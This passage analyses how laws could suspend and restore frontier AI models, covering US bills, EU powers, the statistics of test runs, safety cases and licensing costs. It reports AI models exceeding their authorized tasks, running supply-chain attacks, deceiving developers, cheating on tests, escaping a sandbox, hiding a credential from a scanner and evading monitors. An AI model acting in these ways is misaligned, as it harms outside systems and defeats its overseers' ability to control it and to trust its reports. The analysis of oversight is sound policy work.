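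A bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar would allow something similar. It would ban superintelligence and license advanced models that fall short of it. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve those models before deployment, and it could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. An order to modify the model would suit this case because its purpose would be to repair the model.

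Other bills that require review before release would work differently. Under the American AI Security Act, reviewers would look for dangerous hacking and weapons capabilities, so they might have no grounds to object to this model. If its developer retrained it and the National Security Agency missed its deadline, the new version could go on sale after no more than 60 days.

The Secretary probably could not suspend the model under the FRONTIER Act. The overstepping fits part of the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user. But the Secretary would also need to find an impending risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and a thousand small oversteps a day don't add up to one large incident. He would have a better chance with a partial order. For example, if the model worked unattended in power companies,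 he could argue that the danger there was imminent and bar only that use.

If the Secretary did suspend the model, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the order run for up to 135 days before he had to renew it. The developer could shorten this slightly by requesting a hearing on the day it received the order. The Secretary would then have to rule by day 30, the provisional order would lapse a week later, and a final order would expire by day 127. With three renewals, the model would be off the market for more than a year.

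The Secretary bears the burden of proof at the first hearing, but that burden would shift during those months. The bill does not assign a burden when the developer later applies to have the order lifted, so in practice the developer would have to persuade him. He could summarily reject a second application that contained little new. If he missed the 14-day deadline to answer, the order would stay in force. At renewal he would bear the burden again, because he would need a new finding based on current facts. A developer with 100 clean test tasks might therefore fail to get its model back in the second month but succeed in the fifth with the same evidence.

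Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would almost certainly lose, because it would have to convince a judge that harm on the same scale was imminent. If it won, the judge would presumably decide when the model could return. Federal courts normally limit a restraining order issued without notice to 14 days, with one extension. A longer injunction usually lasts until a judge changes it, and whoever wants the change has to justify it. The draft would therefore make a model hard to suspend, but if those rules applied, a model under a lasting injunction could stay off the market longer than under the FRONTIER Act.

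The government might also be able to bypass the judge. Cimino wrote that the draft's blocking power "doesn't replace" export controls. That is hard to reconcile with Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), which reports that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by going to court. If Cimino is right, a Secretary who expected to lose in court could send another letter like the one in June without having to show any catastrophe.

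In the European Union, the Commission could restrict this model without finding that a catastrophe is imminent. It would probably first ask the developer to reduce the risk. If it did restrict the model, the model would stay off the European market until somebody, presumably the Commission, lifted the restriction.

With no new law, the developer would decide whether to withdraw the model, repair it while customers kept using it, or do nothing. A Commerce Secretary could still try an export order, which has no expiry date. States could also go to court. Mowshowitz's newsletter reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If a judge agreed, OpenAI would probably have to show that it had those safeguards, much as it would under a license. Calvin reads Anthropic's draft as taking this option away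 from the states. Cimino says Anthropic will clarify that states keep a role in regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model.

Under all of these systems, the model stays on sale if nobody acts on the evaluator's finding. That includes licensing, because the agency has already approved the model. The systems differ in what it takes to suspend the model and what happens after a suspension.

| System | Could anyone suspend this model? | Who decides its return? | If nobody acts once it is suspended |
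|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-style license | Yes | The agency, after the developer proves the repair | It stays off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably not, except perhaps for risky uses | Commerce Secretary | It returns within 45 days, or within 135 if there is a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | Almost certainly not | Presumably a federal judge | It stays off under a lasting injunction |
| EU powers | Yes | Presumably the Commission | It stays off the European market |
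| No new law | Only the developer, or the government through an export order or lawsuit | Whoever suspended it, or a judge | It stays off |

The table suggests that an existing export order is a greater threat to a developer than either American stop power. It also suggests that, for a behavioral failure like this one, the main weakness of the stop powers is the standard of proof. Putting the burden of proof on the company would not help much if somebody still had to show that a catastrophe was imminent before the process could start.

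The draft bill's thresholds require a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, not the harm itself. Mowshowitz therefore overstates the problem in complaining that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would trigger nothing without harm on that scale. But Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have disclosed so far has caused that much harm, so officials have no past case to cite.

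The "duty of care" that senators discussed in September, according to Reuters, would fit this model better. A developer that knew about the 2% rate and did nothing would struggle to show the Secretary that it was taking reasonable steps.

### Orders that expire and orders that don't

Supporters of expiring orders can point to the June suspension, when Lutnick's letter had no end date and Anthropic could only negotiate. With an expiry date, the government must gather evidence again or let the model return, so an official with a weak case or a grudge can't keep a model off the market by doing nothing. But a model may also return because time ran out, even if its developer never tried to repair it. An open-ended order keeps an unrepaired model away from users, but it can also hold back a repaired one if nobody reads the developer's paperwork.

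For the model that oversteps, an early return would be a tolerable mistake, because each overstep does limited harm and the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off again within hours. An unjustified ban of several months could use up most of the model's commercial life. If the developer had published the weights, an order could not recall the copies, so its expiry date would hardly matter. Expiring orders are riskiest for a model that might, on rare occasions, make a single very harmful mistake in circumstances that testers cannot reproduce.

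Expiring orders also depend on the government's access to information inside the company, because the Secretary would need current evidence to renew an order and only the developer would be running the model. Mowshowitz points out that under Anthropic's draft, the government's only source inside a lab would probably be an evaluator the lab had chosen. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers have the same weakness, although they would need a government license. Bullock says Anthropic's draft does not require one for its evaluators.

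Mowshowitz would let officials take a model down first and then allow a quick challenge in court. The June option in Anthropic's framework is similar. It would let the government act quickly on weak evidence for a short time, but require strong evidence, tested by a judge, for a longer suspension. A judge would still have to decide whether to end the suspension, so the law would need to specify what the developer must show by then.

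Lawmakers could also let a suspended model return if the agency misses its deadline, but start the agency's clock only when the developer has answered every deficiency, as the FDA does for drug trials. This would stop an official from keeping a model off the market by ignoring a complete application, without letting a developer get its model back by waiting. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the order stays in force if the Secretary ignores the developer's application, but it eventually expires even if the developer has repaired nothing.

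### Whether a retrained model is a new one

The developer of the overstepping model could add a monitor that blocks unauthorized access, which leaves the weights unchanged. It could also retrain the model, which changes the weights, or replace it with a new model trained from scratch, which may have learned the same behavior. A law has to specify which of the resulting systems still count as the suspended model and which need fresh approval.

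Whether a repaired model counts as a new product determines how long the repair keeps it off the market, because a new product would have to go through the whole licensing review again. The American AI Security Act would treat a model as new after any "substantial modification," a term the FRONTIER Act also uses.

The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes) and adding a feature. Retraining a model to stop it from overstepping changes the model, not how it is deployed, so on a literal reading it would not qualify. But the bill's definition of a frontier model mentions "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies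 that retraining does qualify. The under secretary would have 180 days to write criteria that could resolve this. For now, the ambiguity has little practical effect, because a developer that substantially modifies a model has to publish a new report but does not need permission.

The bill's emergency orders use a different and clearer test based on the model's weights, so a developer can't avoid an order by retraining the model slightly. Because the test also covers retrained versions and an order may suspend development as well as sale, a broadly worded order would prohibit the retraining meant to fix the fault. The Secretary would need to write an exception for repair work, and could use it to name the tests that the retrained version must pass.

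The test would miss a replacement trained from scratch, unless the developer had trained it largely on the suspended model's outputs. The developer might use the same data and methods and get the same behavior. The Secretary could amend the order to name the new model, but only if he knew it existed.

Under Anthropic's framework, developers would have to publish a new system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, when they release a model that is materially more capable than their earlier models or has materially weaker safeguards. A repaired model normally meets neither condition, so it could return to service without a new card. That is reasonable if the repair is a new filter, but less reasonable if the developer retrained the model, because retraining can change behavior unintentionally.

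A developer has reason to call a retrained model new when it wants to escape an order, and to call it the old model repaired when it wants to avoid a fresh review. The FRONTIER Act adds to this problem by barring the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order against substantially similar activity unless the facts are materially different. If a retrained model went back on sale and overstepped again at the same rate, its developer could argue that the facts had not changed. Lawmakers could prevent this by treating the retrained model as the old one when deciding whether an order covers it, and as a new one when deciding how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

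## Whether tests can show that a bad behavior has been removed

A developer that wants a suspended model returned to service will usually offer test results. Whichever side bears the burden of proof, the regulator has to judge how much those results prove. If they prove little, an approval based on them gives little assurance that the bad behavior is gone.

### How many clean runs are enough

A developer that runs *n* independent tests and sees no misbehavior can say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves in less than about 3/*n* of its tasks. A model that misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its tasks has probability (1 − *p*)^*n* of completing all *n* tests without misbehaving. This is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small, and it falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.

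Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 test runs with no failures. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean about 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 30 million test runs with no failures. That is a huge testing program, although customers would give the model as many tasks in three days.

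If the developer sees one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and ruling out the same rate takes about 47,000 runs. The developer may be tempted to adjust the model and start the count again. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests, so a developer whose repairs did nothing would still have about an even chance of a clean series within 14 attempts. A regulator would therefore need to see every series of tests, including the failed ones.

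Runs may also not be independent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, and 30,000 clean runs by isolated agents would have provided little evidence of how agents behave as a group.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. When they do not, extra runs only measure the wrong thing more precisely.

### Training against covert behavior

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published a study on training models not to act covertly, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against such behavior before acting, then tested them in more than 180 scenarios that differed from the training. The rate of covert behavior fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

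This is a large improvement, and the rates in ordinary use would probably be lower because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke misbehavior. But o3 still misbehaved in 0.4% of runs, so a regulator that demanded removal would have to refuse it, while one that demanded a large reduction could accept it.

The trained models also reasoned more often that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert behavior rarer, and that reducing it made the behavior more common. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognizing tests. Running more of the same tests would not resolve this, because they would all have the same bias.

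Another unwanted behavior, cheating on hacking tests, has changed little from one model to the next. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%.

### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI had an accident of its own in July 2026 while testing several models on one hacking challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

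AISI then simulated that kind of situation for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September. The model gets a difficult hacking task on which earlier attempts have failed, and someone seems to have left the internet connection on by mistake. Other AI models simulate everything it interacts with. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others will install) in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block such activity.

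When OpenAI released Astra, it said the model was better aligned than Sol and had evidence for that claim. The table compares AISI's result with four results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a forbidden target during a nearly impossible hacking task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
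| Serious misbehavior in simulated employee tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsifies research data | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completes a supply-chain attack on software outside its task | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Suppose a regulator had suspended Sol for exceeding its authorized tasks, and OpenAI had offered Astra as the repaired version. The first four tests would have supported its return to service, two of them overwhelmingly, but AISI's would have suggested that the repair had made the problem worse.

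OpenAI's and AISI's hacking tests both give the model a very hard task and a forbidden shortcut. Astra never took the shortcut in OpenAI's test but often took it in AISI's. OpenAI wrote its test after the Hugging Face attack and says it did not train Astra on anything built to match the test. It also warns that a rate of zero against two planted targets does not establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's older tests, which put a model to work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and check whether it sabotages safety research. Astra never did so.

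The wording of instructions also made a big difference. In earlier AISI figures that OpenAI published, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, but in none of 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm that false data would do. By the 3/*n* formula, 20,000 clean runs put the rate below about 1 in 6,700. But this limit applies only to users who write such careful instructions, so a regulator that tested the model only with them could clear it for customers who write less careful ones.

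Apollo put little weight on its low rates. It had three days for the work, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra remarked in about half of the samples that it might be in a test. AISI's high rate would overstate the danger if Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, but AISI thinks the model might try the same thing outside a simulation.

The employee-task test is the most useful template for a decision on a suspended model. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had both Sol and Astra continue each one in a simulated workspace, and counted actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Sol took 73 such actions and Astra took 34, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A regulator could likewise run the suspended model and its repaired version on the same past tasks.

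The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI asked another model to pick out the real record from a pair, the other model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI cautions that its staff's tasks differ from its customers'. If Astra's rate did hold, 10 million tasks a day would produce about 6,300 serious cases.

Results like these go out of date quickly. By early December, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on general release. AISI had expected its hardest hacking test to last for months, but the new model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

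### Looking for the cause

A repair is more convincing when the developer knows what caused the fault. AI developers can rarely identify a cause as specific as the software function that Boeing rewrote in the 737 MAX.

Anthropic looked for a cause after four of its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. A testing partner had told the models they had no internet access but mistakenly left it on. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. It kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence otherwise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

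Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The safeguards that CAISI tested before Fable 5 returned would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, so Fable 5's customers were better protected than the testing partner. But the June review covered misuse by people, and Anthropic's own pre-release audits had not revealed misbehavior this serious.

Anthropic found no single root cause for the model's habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence, but it did find that training on flawed tasks that a model can pass by cheating plausibly contributes to this kind of attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained to cheat on such tasks attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models they tried did so. Removing flawed tasks from training is therefore a sensible repair. If a developer showed it had done this,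 that would be some evidence, beyond clean test results, that the bad behavior was gone.

Newer models still misbehave, though less often than Mythos 5. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's test is designed to provoke misbehavior, which inflates these rates. The models acted harmfully only when they had concluded that something about the situation was fake.

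Anthropic has since added tests for this kind of incident and expects that other gaps remain. Developers tend to write a test for a failure after it happens, which helps them judge the repair but not find the next fault. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

### Safety cases

If no single test is enough, a regulator can ask the developer to explain in a safety case how its evidence fits together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In November OpenAI said it had introduced them too, along with a requirement for stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

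The simplest safety case argues that a model cannot do the dangerous thing. In 2024, AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking. The argument no longer works for the strongest models, since OpenAI itself rates Astra's hacking ability as Critical, the level at which a model can attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A safety case for these models has to rest on how the model behaves and on what would stop it if it misbehaved.

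The developer of a model that had been using access nobody gave it might argue that the retrained version does so in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, that the test tasks came from real customers, that a monitor blocks most of the remaining attempts, and that staff could withdraw the model within an hour. Each claim needs its own evidence. An official who doubted the monitor could reject that claim and ask for better evidence without rejecting the others. This would help the developer more than a plain refusal.

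The developer writes the safety case, however, and has an interest in leaving out unfavorable results. If OpenAI had written one for Astra from its own tests alone, it would have looked strong. An independent tester with the right to add evidence would be at least as important as the safety case format.

### Returning in stages

Supporters of a quick return can accept most of this and still argue that the model can return without proof that the fault is gone. The developer can bring it back for a few users, watch it closely and withdraw it if the fault reappears. Regulators used similar reasoning when they brought back dangerous drugs through restricted programs.

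OpenAI paused access to a model built to work on its own for very long periods after it misbehaved during limited use by employees, in ways that earlier tests had missed. The model got around its sandbox and posted results on a public website, though its user had told it to post them only to the company's Slack. In another case, it split a security credential in two so that a scanner would not recognize it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. OpenAI then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor.

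OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks. But the Hugging Face attack started in a hacking test, not in the kind of employee session the new monitor covered, so a staged return protects only the places where monitoring is installed.

A small first stage would limit failures. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks would fail about 1,000 times a day at full scale, but only about once a day if its first users gave it 10,000 tasks a day. Three days without a failure at that level would also provide 30,000 runs of real use, which are much better evidence than simulated runs.

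This works only if the monitor detects failures. If it catches half of them, 30,000 runs without an alarm show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. For some failures, the share it catches may be close to zero. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behavior reliably.

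Monitoring may also get harder. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to reveal misbehavior in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI still released the model because it judged Astra more likely than Sol to respect restrictions, but it monitors all external use that involves software tools. At the end of November, it proposed that developers agree to limit how powerful their systems become until safeguards catch up, starting with reliable monitoring of a model's behavior, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A regulator could also require reliable monitoring before a suspended model returns to service, and refuse a staged return if the monitor failed to catch the original fault in a replay.

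Withdrawing a model quickly does little about a single catastrophic failure. It also depends on someone acting promptly, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face attack.

Returning a model to service in stages also requires legal authority that lasts through every stage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the limits on a partly restored model would end when the order expired, unless the Commerce Secretary could justify renewing it. If the first stage produced no conclusive evidence, the order could lapse and the model could go straight from a few customers to all of them.

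## What licensing would cost in speed and innovation

Licensing would delay the release of new models because tests and reviews take time, and developers would lose sales while they waited. Suspending a model would take it away from customers who may already rely on it. Developers would also have to pay for compliance, and some might give up on products they would otherwise have sold.

China offers some evidence on how licensing might affect speed and innovation. Since August 2023, it has required companies to register many AI services, including chatbots, before offering them to the public.

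### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated the rate since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, up from about 8 before then.

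If model scores rise 14 points a year, a 90-day review would leave the public with models that score about 3.5 points lower than those it would otherwise have. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart. It is also about equal to the margin of error on a single model's score, so many customers might not notice the difference in everyday work.

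| Wait | Example | Index points at 14 a year | Multiple of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Standard review in the American AI Security Act | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 45 days | Government access period in the AI Safety Board bill | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 90 days | One review under the 2024 Romney bill | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 190 days | Two Romney reviews with their notices | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| About 10 months | Standard FDA drug review | 11.7 | 6.2 |

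The last column matters to developers because the best model rarely stays the best for long. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reported that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model has kept it for about seven weeks. A 45-day wait would take up nearly all of those seven weeks.

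A developer loses its lead only if its rivals have a shorter wait. If every model takes 45 days to clear, the models come out in the same order, only later. If an agency clears one company's model in 30 days and another's in 90, the first company gains two months, which is longer than most leads last. Uneven reviews could therefore damage competition more than slow ones.

If licensing delayed every model by 90 days, the best model on sale would always be 90 days older than it would have been, but the models on sale would keep improving at the same rate. Progress would slow only if the wait held up work on the next model, for example because the developer needed the revenue or wanted to learn from customers. A license that covered only release would let the developer keep using the model internally during the wait.

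This assumes the agency can keep up. Epoch AI's table lists more than 30 models that American companies released in the first seven months of 2026. If each one needed a 90-day review, the agency would have about 14 reviews open at any time. Many of these models are smaller versions that a 10^26 threshold might exclude, but the queue could still delay retrained models returning from a suspension.

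### Registration in China

China's rules apply to generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion or mobilize people. Providers must complete a security assessment and file with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. An application that simply calls an already registered model needs only a lighter local registration. Services used only within a company are generally exempt, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market.

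In February 2026 officials in Beijing reported that the average filing time there had fallen from four months to two after they began giving companies one-on-one guidance (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). The officials were describing their own work, and the figure covers one city. If it is right, even the improved process takes longer than the median model holds the top spot on Epoch's index. But the guidance that halved the wait would cost an American agency very little.

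China's generative AI industry has grown quickly under these rules. The number of registered services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, China Daily, 2025) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By October 31, 2026, it had reached 1,245, and the lighter local register listed another 955 applications (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The regulator registered 133 services in September and October, about 65 a month, compared with 37 a month in 2025. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million*).

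Required registration therefore does not have to stop an industry from growing. But Chinese officials check for different things than an American licensing agency would. Providers must respect "core socialist values" and avoid content the authorities prohibit, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). Officials can check a chatbot's answers on forbidden political subjects with a list of questions. Checking whether an agent will exceed its authorized task takes far more test runs, so a two-month review in China is weak evidence that an American agency could review a frontier model as quickly.

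It is also unclear from the Chinese figures whether registration slows research. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Registration may contribute to the gap, but Chinese developers also have less access to advanced chips, and the rules let them train a new model while they wait to offer the last one.

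### Models outside the license

An American license would delay American companies but not developers elsewhere. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026.

If the lag is four months, a 90-day review would cut a closed model's lead over open models to about one month. The 8-point gap suggests a lead of almost seven months, since the frontier gains 14 points a year, and a review would leave nearly four. The two estimates probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps, but on either one a 90-day review would use up a large part of the lead.

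If licensing delayed a closed model, customers could switch to an open one. In SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. A company that needed help with code might not wait three months for a slightly better closed model.

The gap is larger for hacking, which worried officials most in June. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that month, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

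By these figures, a license would have limited benefits as well as limited costs. If it kept a closed model with a new hacking ability off the market, attackers might be able to download an open model with a similar ability about half a year later. Some abilities are already beyond the reach of any license. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that in October the open model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews don't cover open models.

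Half a year is still useful if defenders spend it fixing software, so it matters who can use the model during the review. Twenty-one major organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch can't prove that the model caused the increase, but Anthropic's partners had been using it to find and fix flaws before any public release. A license that kept everyone out until the review ended would lose that benefit, while one that gave vetted defenders early access could keep most of it.

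The argument about foreign models is weaker for behavioral failures. If a licensed model runs a utility's software and stays within its assigned task, the utility is safer regardless of what a Chinese model does elsewhere. The license would backfire only if it made the utility switch to an unlicensed model that behaved worse.

### What the Fable 5 suspension cost

Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what the June suspension cost the company, but its total revenue sets an upper limit. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at more than $65 billion in August. At that rate, nineteen days of revenue would be about $3.4 billion. The true loss must have been far smaller, because the other Claude models stayed on sale and Anthropic was probably earning less in June than in August.

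Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic would have lost subscribers' payments only if they canceled their plans. Some customers who paid by use must have bought Opus 4.8 instead or postponed their work until July. If Fable 5 would have increased Anthropic's revenue by a tenth, the loss would be about $340 million, but the tenth is a guess.

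Customers who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 had a model that scored 4.8 points lower on Epoch's index, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate. Those who moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro lost less than a point, but that option would have been little help to a company whose tools worked only with Claude. A general index may also understate the loss for people who wanted Fable 5 for one demanding task.

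Some of the cost was legal work. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to find every internal tool that could call the suspended models, including any set to use the latest version automatically. It also advised them to check whether foreign employees could reach the models, record when access stopped, and review their customer commitments and industry rules before moving work to a replacement. Even a company that had barely used Fable 5 might have to do all this.

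The most lasting drawback of licensing may be that it makes businesses and developers more cautious. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the government had no set process for approving frontier models, so businesses might have to use open models they can own or avoid the newest models. It also reported fears that American developers would become more conservative and lose ground to Chinese ones. It is too early to tell whether many customers changed their plans.

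The suspension did not stop Anthropic from releasing other models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, the day Lutnick withdrew the order, and Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 45 days after Fable 5. Opus 5 scores within a point of Fable 5. A 45-day review would therefore have delayed Fable 5 until the day Anthropic, without a license rule, released a nearly equal model. A suspension of several months could last longer than a model's commercial life.

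### The price of compliance

Complying with a license would cost the largest developers little compared with what they already spend. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 test runs without a failure, which would cost $300,000 at an assumed $10 of computing per run. That is 0.003% of $10 billion, the amount of AI spending at which the FRONTIER Act would require a developer to have a verifier. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million at the same price per run would cost $300 million, which even a large company would resist.

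Licensing can protect incumbents because a small developer would pay nearly as much as a large one for the same tests, with far less revenue to cover them. A high threshold would exempt most small developers, but China's rules have no minimum size and cover the makers of virtual assistants, image generators and AI features in cars. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that companies there often have to file twice, once for the algorithm and once for the generative AI service.

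How the law treats modified models matters almost as much. More than half of the models registered in Beijing (109 of 201) were further-trained versions of models already registered, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide*. An American agency that required full approval for every customer's fine-tuned version could spend most of its time on models whose originals it had already examined.

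China appears to be less strict about updates by the original provider. In September and October, the regulator recorded a change to the registration of only one of the more than 1,200 services on its register. Companies must have updated many more models than that, so most updates apparently do not lead to a new entry. This keeps costs down and would let a suspended model return quickly after a repair, but it also means that a registered service may have changed since officials assessed it.

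Companies that follow the rules also compete with those that don't. In July 2026, the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* reported that the first phase of a national campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. Enforcement on that scale needs a large staff, and the United States would need some of that staff capacity too if a license covered more than a handful of companies.

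### Products that never appear

The best-known attempt to measure how many products regulation keeps off the market concerns drugs. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Peltzman studied the 1962 amendments to US drug law, which required proof of effectiveness and ended automatic approval. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a review by critics of the FDA, he fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would introduce each year. He then estimated the number of missing drugs by comparing the model's predictions with the number introduced after 1962.

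Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before, each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman then estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and compared this with the money patients saved by not buying ineffective ones. He found that the losses greatly exceeded the savings and that the net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

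Some of the decline probably had causes other than FDA regulation. The thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, had made companies and doctors more cautious, and researchers may have already made the easier discoveries. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, where the 1962 law did not apply, though the decline there was smaller.

The average cost of developing a new drug rose from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1973, according to figures quoted in *Assessing the Impact of Field of Use Restrictions in Patent Licensing Agreements*. Prices in general rose by about half over those years, so inflation explains only a small part of the increase.

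Congress later tried to recover some of the lost time with a 1992 law on FDA fees, which came with deadlines for reviews. In 2002 Congress's auditors reported that safety problems had led companies to withdraw about 3.1% of drugs approved before the law and about 3.5% of those approved after it. The difference amounts to only a drug or two, so it is weak evidence that faster reviews made drugs more dangerous.

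The deadlines may have done some harm. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last weeks before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. Reviewers short of time may approve what they would otherwise have questioned. Hiring more reviewers is therefore a safer way to shorten waits than tightening deadlines, and an AI agency would need to do both.

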